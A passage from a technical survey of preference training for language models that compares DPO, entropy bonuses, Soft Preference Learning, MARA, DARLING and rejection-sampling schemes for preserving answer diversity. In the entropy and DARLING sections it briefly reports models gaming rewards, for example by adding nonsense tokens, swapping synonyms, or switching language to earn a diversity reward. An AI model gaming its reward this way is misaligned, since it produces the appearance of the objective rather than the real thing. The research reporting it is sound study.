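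Anchoring also does not protect diversity. It uses an early model's answer only as the rejected one, so DPO makes that answer even less likely. In the job example, a badly written answer that advises waiting could keep losing to a polished one that advises speaking up. The policy might then become even less likely to advise waiting, and a higher win rate on AlpacaEval would not reveal the loss.

### Does choosing pairs more carefully help?

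If most of a model's own pairs had become useless, selecting the few good ones should help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online DPO, where the current policy keeps supplying new candidates. The selection method chose prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in DPO's implied score. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, it barely improved win rate over random selection and made each cycle about 20 times slower.

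Oh and colleagues conclude that the model's own candidates are already rich enough for random pairs to work. That is plausible for the early training they studied, which began right after SFT. However, the same result could occur if all the pairs were equally poor, because no selection method could then find a useful contrast. AI judges labeled all the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged them.

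The one exception was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness. Some runs on random pairs collapsed, and average scores on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points. Active selection kept the scores almost unchanged, so it may be useful mainly for protecting models that are prone to collapse.

### Human comparisons in a later Meta project

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies, either at the end of existing conversations or while chatting with a character themselves. The researchers trained a new reward model whenever a batch of comparisons arrived. The next table shows its accuracy on the new batch, next to that of the previous reward model, which had not seen any of the batch:

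| Batch (2024) | Existing chats: previous model | Existing chats: new model | Live chats: previous model | Live chats: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | n/a | 72.5% | n/a | 60.8% |
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The new reward models' accuracy was slightly higher at the end than at the beginning, whereas it should have fallen towards 50% if the annotators' choices had been becoming random. Each batch also seems to have contained preferences that the previous reward model had not learned from earlier data, since that model did little better than chance on the live chats. This assumes that the researchers tested on comparisons they had held out from training, as is usual.

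These figures are compatible with Llama 2's. They cover only three months and begin after the model had been through many versions, so they would miss an early decline. The reward models also had more training data each time, which could hide a moderate rise in noise. Nie and colleagues took candidates from a pool of models or had a model rewrite replies according to experts' instructions, so the candidates did not all come from a single policy that was losing diversity. For the later reinforcement learning, they favoured prompts on which the reward model's scores varied widely, which also steers training away from prompts where all the answers are equally good.

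### Have the answers become the same, or only equally good?

Touvron and colleagues attribute Llama 2's near-ties to the difficulty of choosing between "two equally high-quality responses". They also call these pairs "similar", which could mean that the answers had the same content, not just the same quality. The ratings alone are consistent with either explanation.

Average results are no better at separating the two. In side-by-side tests of the early character-chat versions, people preferred each new version to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The replies may have been nearly interchangeable, or people may have had strong preferences in most conversations, with each version favoured about equally often.

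To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to measure how similar the answers are and also ask for the same judgment more than once:

| Reason for the near-tie | Similarity of the answers | Same person asked again | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly the same | High | Agrees about half the time | Agree about half the time |
| The answers differ, but people are indifferent | Low | Agrees about half the time | Agree about half the time |
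| The answers differ, and people want different things | Low | Usually agrees | Agree about half the time |

Only a few recent studies collect repeated judgments of the same pair. In a separate experiment in *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each pair. An untrained reward model matched a single annotator's choice 59.0% of the time, and training raised this to at most 60.2%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%, so measuring against single labels had hidden most of the improvement. Noisy feedback was still useful, since training on one randomly chosen label per pair worked as well as training on the unanimous pairs alone. Three people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, so some of the unanimous pairs were probably near-ties too.

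Agreement between people does not show whether each person's preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, came closer to testing this. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate one would expect if people had an 80% chance of picking their favoured answer each time. Choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. The sample is small, but many choices recorded as weak preferences may not reflect a preference at all.

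*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that an annotator's choice can reflect a stable preference, a weak one shaped by how the question is asked, or no preference at all, and that the field has no tools to tell these apart. This seems a little too pessimistic, since asking the same question again is a simple test of stability. But repeating questions costs money, and people may give the same answer twice out of habit, for example because they always pick the longer text.

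None of these studies measures both the similarity of answers and repeated human judgments over successive rounds. Wang and colleagues come closest. They tracked both similarity and the quality gap, but used an AI model to do the scoring. Their results suggest that the answers became more alike and closer in quality at the same time, which may also have happened in Llama 2.

A developer who has kept every version of a model could run the missing experiment by having each version answer the same prompts. The same annotators would judge the pairs of answers in random order, and would judge some pairs twice. If near-ties became more common only among pairs whose answers had grown more similar, the developer would need candidate answers from other sources. If near-ties also became more common among dissimilar answers, and annotators had no preference either time, harder prompts would make more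 sense. If each annotator made the same choice both times but annotators disagreed with one another, the near-ties would be worth keeping because they would show where people want different things.

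## Do entropy bonuses and other changes to the objective preserve useful diversity?

Changing the training objective can keep a model's answers more varied, sometimes with no loss of quality. A plain entropy bonus does this poorly because a model can earn it by varying only its wording. Rewarding differences in meaning has worked better on current tests. None of the main studies tested whether the extra variety makes later comparisons more informative.

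### What an entropy bonus rewards

The ordinary entropy bonus changes the objective to

average reward + c · average token entropy

where c sets the strength of the bonus. In other areas of reinforcement learning, it stops a policy from settling on one behaviour too early. Language models choose from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, and this gives them an easy but useless way to raise entropy.

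Suppose a model gives "wait" 90% and "tell" 10% at one position in its answer, which is an entropy of 0.33. An even split would raise the entropy to 0.69. If the model instead spreads 5% of its probability over 100,000 unrelated tokens and divides the rest 90/10, the entropy rises to 1.08. The bonus therefore increases the reward twice as much for adding a little nonsense as for splitting the probability evenly between the two sensible words. With a 5% chance of a random token at every position, only about one 200-token answer in 30,000 would contain no nonsense.

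Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, saw this happen in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. With c at 0.005, the model's entropy exploded by step 40, its next-token probabilities became almost uniform and its text became meaningless. Entropy did not explode at 0.001, but in their main comparison the plain bonus raised average accuracy only from 44.2% to 44.5%.

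A model can also collect the bonus while writing fluently. The entropy of a whole answer splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(kind of advice) + average H(wording, given the advice)

With three kinds of advice, the first part cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose each answer also contains 40 places where the model picks between two synonyms with a 90/10 split. Making all 40 splits 50/50 raises the second part from 13 to 28. The model can therefore increase the bonus far more by varying synonyms than by varying its advice, and could get most of the bonus while always telling the user to wait. This may be worse for a judge than no bonus, because the candidates then differ in more ways that don't matter.

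*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning. A model can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among words that are plausible in context but lead to invalid arguments. Measuring entropy over whole answers does not solve the problem. Wrong answers far outnumber right ones, so most ways of spreading probability over more answers add wrong ones.

In models that have not learned to inflate token entropy, it is still informative about semantic diversity. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that the two rise together, and that the relationship is nearly three times as strong after fine-tuning. But this correlation across ordinary outputs does not show that rewarding token entropy directly in training would increase semantic diversity.

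### Entropy control in reasoning models

Most research on entropy concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. The relationship closely fitted

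R = −a · e^H + b

where R is performance on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. At zero entropy, R equals b − a, so the curve implies a ceiling that more training of the same kind cannot raise.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that entropy falls when training rewards answers the model was already likely to give, and rises when it rewards unlikely ones. To delay the collapse, Cui and colleagues therefore targeted the tokens behind it, those with a high covariance between probability and credit. Their Clip-Cov method clips the updates from these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. On a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 45.8% with GRPO to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov, according to the methods' *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library. The gain at 7 billion parameters was only 2.0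 points.

Even that smaller gain did not appear in the comparison by Jiang, Li and colleagues. On their 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov scored 44.5%, no better than the plain entropy bonus, and Clip-Cov scored 43.0%, below training with no entropy control. Their own method, SIREN, reached 46.1%. It measures entropy only among the most probable tokens, at the positions where the model is least certain, and aims for the entropy the model had at the start of training instead of continually raising it. The score from voting over repeated answers rose more, from 48.7% to 54.6%, which suggests that the answers varied in a useful way.

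*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems, even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training. The accuracy of a same-sized model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew to the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also describes runs in which low entropy was a sign of productive learning, and recommends checking entropy alongside validation results. The curve from Cui and colleagues therefore describes what usually happens during training but does not establish that raising entropy would improve performance.

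Entropy also depends on technical choices unrelated to anyone's preferences. Many algorithms clip updates, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under certain conditions, that limiting increases in probability lowers entropy and limiting decreases raises it, even if the rewards are random. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context.

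For preference training, the usual bonuses are also too small to preserve minority views. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy term magnifies reward gaps exponentially, just as the KL penalty does. If c multiplies the entropy of the whole answer, the optimal policy raises the judges' odds to the power 1/c. At c = 0.001, even a 51/49 preference leads the policy to give the majority's answer almost every time. The entropy term would have to be hundreds of times stronger for the minority's answer to keep appearing.

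### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues made the entropy term stronger without also tying the policy more closely to the reference model. A KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ ref) = H(π, ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log ref(y) over the policy's own answers, and it is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. The usual penalty gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives them separate weights:

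average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, ref)

The optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α)

and the DPO version of the loss is

−log σ( α · log(π(A)/π(B)) − β · log(ref(A)/ref(B)) )

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. With a larger α, the policy raises the judges' odds to the power 1/α, so the exponent is smaller. In the example where 80% of judges prefer the advice to wait and the reference model is evenly split, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α has this effect:

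| α | α/β | Odds in favour of waiting | Share of answers with the minority's advice | Sets of four needed to expect it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 260,000 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 26,000 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 260 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 | 6% | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 1 or 2 |

At α = 1, the policy's answers match the split among the judges, but Slocum and colleagues got the best results from much smaller values of α. Their maths experiments used α/β ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, and their sample stories used 2. At those settings, a judge comparing four candidates would still hardly ever see the advice that 20% of judges prefer.

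A large α lowers quality partly because it also shrinks the exponent on the reference model. Suppose the reference model considers a garbled answer a billion times less likely than a good one. At α/β = 10, that factor shrinks to about eight, so the policy depends almost entirely on the reward to avoid garbled text. Random mistakes by the judges also affect the policy more, because it no longer overrides them by following the majority.

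The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers. It evens out their probabilities but keeps their order, so the best answer remains the most likely. Ordinary temperature changes each token separately, and one bad token can spoil the rest of the text. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then compared the results on nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures in all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p, in six.

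The models also responded 32 times to each of 60 political statements. At α/β = 2, Soft Preference Learning's answers varied in their level of agreement more than DPO's normally do, and about as much as DPO's did at a temperature of 1.4. DPO's text at that temperature often broke down into fragments of code and non-words, while Soft Preference Learning's remained readable.

The maths results show what the extra variety costs. The table gives the share of school maths problems for which at least one attempt was right:

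| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft, α/β = 1.1 | Soft, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

Soft Preference Learning helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and a slightly higher ratio turned the gain into a loss. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO did better on the hard school problems, while Soft Preference Learning did better on a harder set.

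The clearest benefit was in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was after SFT. Ratios above 1 reversed this, eventually leaving the model better calibrated than before preference training, with about the same accuracy as DPO. This fits the finding in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that models whose entropy collapses further are worse calibrated.

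### Is the method unstable?

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, tested Soft Preference Learning on four models and found the results erratic. Their own method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average reward is at least as high as ordinary training achieves. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model. The table gives a diversity score, averaged over vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, followed by a quality score from GPT-4o:

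| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary objective | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

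Soft Preference Learning produced the most varied answers on the larger Qwen model but the least varied and worst answers on the larger Llama model. Pan and colleagues blame the separation of entropy from cross-entropy. That explanation is hard to accept, because QEMPO-KL separates them too. Collecting the terms in the QEMPO-KL loss gives exactly the Soft Preference Learning loss, with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01 at the values they used. QEMPO is the same loss with α = 0.004 and β = 0. The experiment therefore compares settings of one method and shows that the right setting varies between models.

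QEMPO's success is also hard to attribute to its theory. At α = 0.004, its optimal policy would raise the judges' odds to the power 250, compared with 100 for the ordinary objective in the same experiment. If training had reached the optimum, QEMPO's answers should have been less varied. One pass through the data at a low learning rate probably left every model close to where it started. Much of the gain was in vocabulary. For the smaller Qwen model, QEMPO scored 3.8 points higher than the ordinary objective on vocabulary and 1.4 points higher on meaning.

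In a separate maths experiment, where the model generated new answers during training, QEMPO had the same problem as the plain bonus. The model could still improve its objective on wrong, unrewarded answers by becoming more random, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues stabilised training by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. The resulting model was about as accurate on a single attempt as a model trained the ordinary way, and more accurate over many attempts.

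### Rewarding rare answers

Some methods leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' version, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), tries to make all good answers equally likely. It first picks out the sampled answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. Among these, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

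R(z) + β · (log ref(z) − log ref(y))

The extra reward cancels the advantage that common answers get from their higher probability under the reference model. For example, the reference model solves the maths problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare one 5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the rare method's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, and the optimal policy uses each method half the time.

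In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The results for open-ended requests were weaker. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward model and scored its answers with a different one:

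| | Score from the other reward model | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality, but embedding diversity stayed below its starting level. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose by less than the standard error of about 0.25 with the usual KL penalty, but by more than twice the standard error with the forward penalty. Diversity gains may have been limited partly because MARA balances exact texts. Two good answers that both advise waiting count as separate texts, so a kind of advice that can be worded in more ways can still dominate.

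Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by the share of answers in its group that reached the same outcome. A lower limit on that share keeps rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. In theory, the policy then produces each outcome in proportion to its reward.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and compared it with GRPO and FlowRL, another method that tries to match probabilities to rewards. The table shows the share of all valid solutions that each trained model found:

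| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains from any change to the objective, but the puzzles suit the method unusually well. A program can check whether two graphs are the same, but it is much harder to tell whether two pieces of advice are. The method also needs a meaningful zero point for rewards, which a Bradley-Terry reward model lacks because only the differences between its scores matter. Under inverse probability scaling, adding 100 to every score would make all answers almost equally likely, including bad ones. Group size also matters, and groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the causal graphs.

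### Rewarding differences in meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a method called DARLING to address the problem of recognising equivalent answers. They trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two answers are essentially the same. During the language model's training, DARLING multiplies each candidate answer's reward by its diversity, measured as the share of the other candidates that the classifier labels as different from it.

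In the earlier GRPO example about the job search, each of the two "wait" answers differs from two of the other three candidates, so it keeps two thirds of its reward. The question about the user's reasons and the advice to speak up keep all of theirs. The next table shows each answer's credit, which here is its reward minus the group average:

| Candidate | Reward score | Ordinary credit | With inverse probability scaling | With DARLING |
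|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" (each of two) | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Question about reasons | 1.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| "Tell your manager now" | 1.4 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +0.6 |

Both methods raise the question's credit from a fifth of the top answer's to a third or more. Neither can reward an answer that is missing from the candidates, so they can slow the loss of an answer but cannot bring it back once the policy has practically stopped giving it.

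Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. They compared DARLING with GRPO, with a version of GRPO that favours improbable answers, and with DivPO, which chooses varied training pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and the number of distinct answers on a test called NoveltyBench:

| | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
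|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO favouring improbable answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | n/a | n/a |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

When asked to name one shop for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model said Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers.

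The diversity reward accounts for only part of these gains. Li and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny score differences. Making only that change raised the smaller model's win rate to 52.6%, and this increase accounts for more than half of the total improvement. It barely affected diversity, raising the number of distinct answers from 2.08 to 2.28. NoveltyBench is also a favourable test for DARLING, because DARLING's classifier learned from the same human judgments that the benchmark's classifier uses.

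Replacing the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences gave similar quality but only 3.59 distinct answers. On maths problems, models exploited this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. With a classifier trained for maths, DARLING improved a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy over GRPO by 3.5 points on one attempt and 7.6 points over 128 attempts. This suggests that more varied answers during training helped the model find better ones.

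### Other divergences

Another option is to reverse the KL penalty. The forward version, KL(ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers, so the policy pays for dropping an answer that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy is then

π*(y) = β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the 80/20 example with β at 0.1, this formula gives the minority's advice 3.5% of the time, so it would appear about once in every seven sets of four. That is a huge improvement on one answer in a million.

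Even with forward KL, a policy under a weak enough penalty still concentrates on the highest-reward answers, and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If SFT has already removed a viewpoint, neither forward nor reverse KL will restore it. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports better results from forward KL and a related measure on maths and database queries, both on single attempts and over several. Its method keeps returning to answers from the initial model, which also helped the trained model retain older skills.

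### Stories that still follow the same pattern

Researchers judged most of these methods by the same kinds of measure that motivated them, such as embeddings or the number of distinct answers. A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, looked instead at two features of stories: the type of opening and the emotional arc, or how the mood rises and falls. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis suggested that the preference data slightly favoured certain patterns and that training amplified them.

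One would expect this if a method protects only the differences it measures. Two stories can have different characters, settings and vocabulary and still open with a line of dialogue and end in a reconciliation. An embedding may place them far apart, and a classifier may label them distinct. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. The same could happen with advice if the answers vary in tone and detail but all assume the same view of what an employee owes an employer.

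### Does the extra variety improve comparisons?

None of these experiments answers that question, because none of the researchers showed the more varied answers to new judges, collected the judges' choices, and tested whether those choices produced a better reward model. Slocum and colleagues trained on a fixed set of preferences, as Pan and colleagues did in their main comparison. In their tests on open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues sampled new answers throughout training, but scored them with a fixed reward model. Sinha and colleagues used rewards that a program can compute.

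Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, come closest to linking diversity with comparison data. They build DPO pairs from a base model's answers, which a finished model has rewritten, and the finished model's own answers, after filtering the candidates for safety and quality. But they aim to make the trained model's answers more varied, not to learn more about what people prefer.

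DARLING's better maths scores are indirect evidence that variety can make feedback more useful, at least when the feedback is already accurate. Human comparisons are a harder case, because judges may be inconsistent and extra differences between answers can mislead a reward model. A direct test would train two policies from the same SFT model, one with the ordinary objective and one with a method such as DARLING. The same judges would compare equal numbers of answers from each policy, and researchers would train a reward model on each set of choices. They would then test both reward models on answers from many other sources, including kinds of answer the ordinary policy had stopped giving.

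## Can rejection sampling find useful pairs in a narrowed model?

Rejection sampling can find a useful pair in a narrowed model if the rarer kind of answer still turns up about once in a few hundred samples. If it turns up once in a million, no practical amount of sampling will find it reliably. Training only on the best samples may also narrow the model further, and choosing answers with extreme scores tends to pick answers that the reward model has scored wrongly.

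Developers use rejection sampling in two ways. In best-of-n fine-tuning, they draw n answers to a prompt and train the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. In pair selection, they draw n answers and choose two for a judge to compare or for a DPO update. Unlike best-of-n fine-tuning, which needs only one good answer, pair selection needs two answers that differ in a useful way.

### How many samples does a rare answer take?

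If a kind of answer has probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Probability of the answer | Chance of seeing it in 4 samples | In 64 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 19% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 4% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.006% | about 3 million |

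The last row is the earlier case in which 20% of judges favour some advice and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives it once in a million answers. The 1% row is more manageable, since generating 299 answers by computer costs far less than having people read them. But the developer still has to find the rare answer among the 299. A reward score can pick it out only if it scores unusually high or low. Otherwise the developer needs a tool that groups answers by meaning, such as the classifier used in DARLING.

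Raising the sampling temperature makes rare answers more likely. Meta did this for Llama 2, using best-of-n fine-tuning for most of the model's preference training. Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward among them. After RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and they had to readjust the temperature as training changed the model.

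Suppose the first word of an answer decides between two kinds of advice, and one of the words has a probability of 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases this to 2.8%, and the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of drawing that word at least once falls from 299 to about 105. A word at 0.01% rises to 0.08%, which still requires about 3,600 samples. The higher temperature also produces more mistakes in the rest of the answer.

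### The gap between the best and worst answers

Drawing more samples is a slow way to get two answers of different quality. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst answers is 2.1 standard deviations with four samples and 3.5 with 16. The next table compares a varied model, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, with a narrowed one at 0.1. The percentages are the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a judge prefers the best answer to the worst when their rewards differ by the expected gap.

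| Samples | Expected gap, varied model | Expected gap, narrowed model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 (89%) | 0.21 (55%) |
| 16 | 3.53 (97%) | 0.35 (59%) |
| 64 | 4.7 (99%) | 0.47 (62%) |
| 200 | 5.5 (over 99%) | 0.55 (63%) |

Four answers from the varied model thus give a much clearer contrast than 200 from the narrowed one. Matching that contrast would take around 10^24 samples from the narrowed model.

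Real rewards don't have to follow a normal distribution. A narrowed model might give nearly the same answer 99 times in 100 and something completely different once. The chance of drawing that rare answer then matters more than the standard deviation.

### Which two answers make the best pair?

DPO pairs usually consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring sampled answers, but this works less well as the number of samples grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 for four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral. None improved steadily, and the instruction-tuned Llama got worse.

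They then chose pairs from seven positions in each prompt's score distribution, which were the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They tested all 21 combinations on four models, which meant training 84 models. The best pair was usually the answer two standard deviations above the mean and the one two below it. With the instruction-tuned Llama, this pair gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

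The problem seems to come mainly from using the worst answer as the rejected one. The highest-scoring answer still worked well as the preferred one, as long as the rejected answer was not the very worst. Pairing the best answer with the worst also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so poor that the model learns little from avoiding it. *TPO* (2024) likewise found that DPO worked best on maths problems when the rejected answers had moderate rewards.

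The simpler rule they finally recommend takes the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as approximating the point two standard deviations below the mean, but if rewards were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 below. The exact position therefore probably doesn't matter much.

Choosing answers by their position in the reward distribution is less reliable in a narrowed model, because the distance between positions shrinks with the spread. There is always one answer near two standard deviations above the mean and another near two below, even if both give the same advice in slightly different words. A developer would also need to set a minimum difference in reward or content and skip prompts whose answers don't meet it.

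Answers from earlier rounds are another source of candidates. Jin and colleagues found that larger candidate sets improved training, with diminishing returns. In a separate test on a small Gemma model, adding answers from all previous rounds raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 66.6% to 72.5%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%.

### Sampling from the policy that training aims for

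Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, wanted training pairs that resemble what the finished model will write. Their method, RSO, imitates the optimal policy before anyone has trained it. Because that policy weights the reference model's answers by e^(reward/β), RSO draws answers from the SFT model and accepts each one with probability

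e^((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the answers not yet accepted. Here are the initial acceptance rates for the answers about the job search, using the scores from the earlier GRPO example:

| Answer | Score | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.6 | 85% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Question about reasons | 1.0 | 92% | 45% | 2% |
| "Tell your manager now" | 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

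With a very large β, rejection sampling keeps nearly every answer. As β approaches zero, it keeps only the top-scoring answer, which is the same as best-of-n. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β only if the reward model is accurate. They tested four values from 0 to 5, and 0.5 worked best.

They drew 64 answers per prompt, used RSO to keep eight, had a reward model label pairs of these, and trained a 770-million-parameter model with the DPO loss. For comparison, they trained the same model on an existing dataset of human comparisons and on unselected answers from the SFT model. An AI judge compared the results with reference texts, and human raters chose the best of the three models' answers:

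| Source of pairs | Summaries: AI judge | Dialogue: AI judge | Summaries: chosen by people | Dialogue: chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| SFT model's answers | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

Training on pairs from all 64 answers, without selection, gave only 68.8% on summaries, so the gain came from selection rather than the number of samples.

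RSO improves quality, but it isn't designed to protect diversity. If it works perfectly, its samples are only as diverse as the optimal policy's. Even at β = 0.5, the minority's advice in the 80/20 example would make up only about 6% of those samples. The reward model also labels all the new pairs, so they contain no new information about what people want.

### Choosing rare good answers over common poor ones

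Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, propose a selection rule called DivPO that does aim for variety. It works in four steps:

1. Draw a set of answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ controls how far each pool extends, as a percentage of the range.
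3. Take the rarest answer in the top pool as the preferred one.
4. Take the most common answer in the bottom pool as the rejected one.

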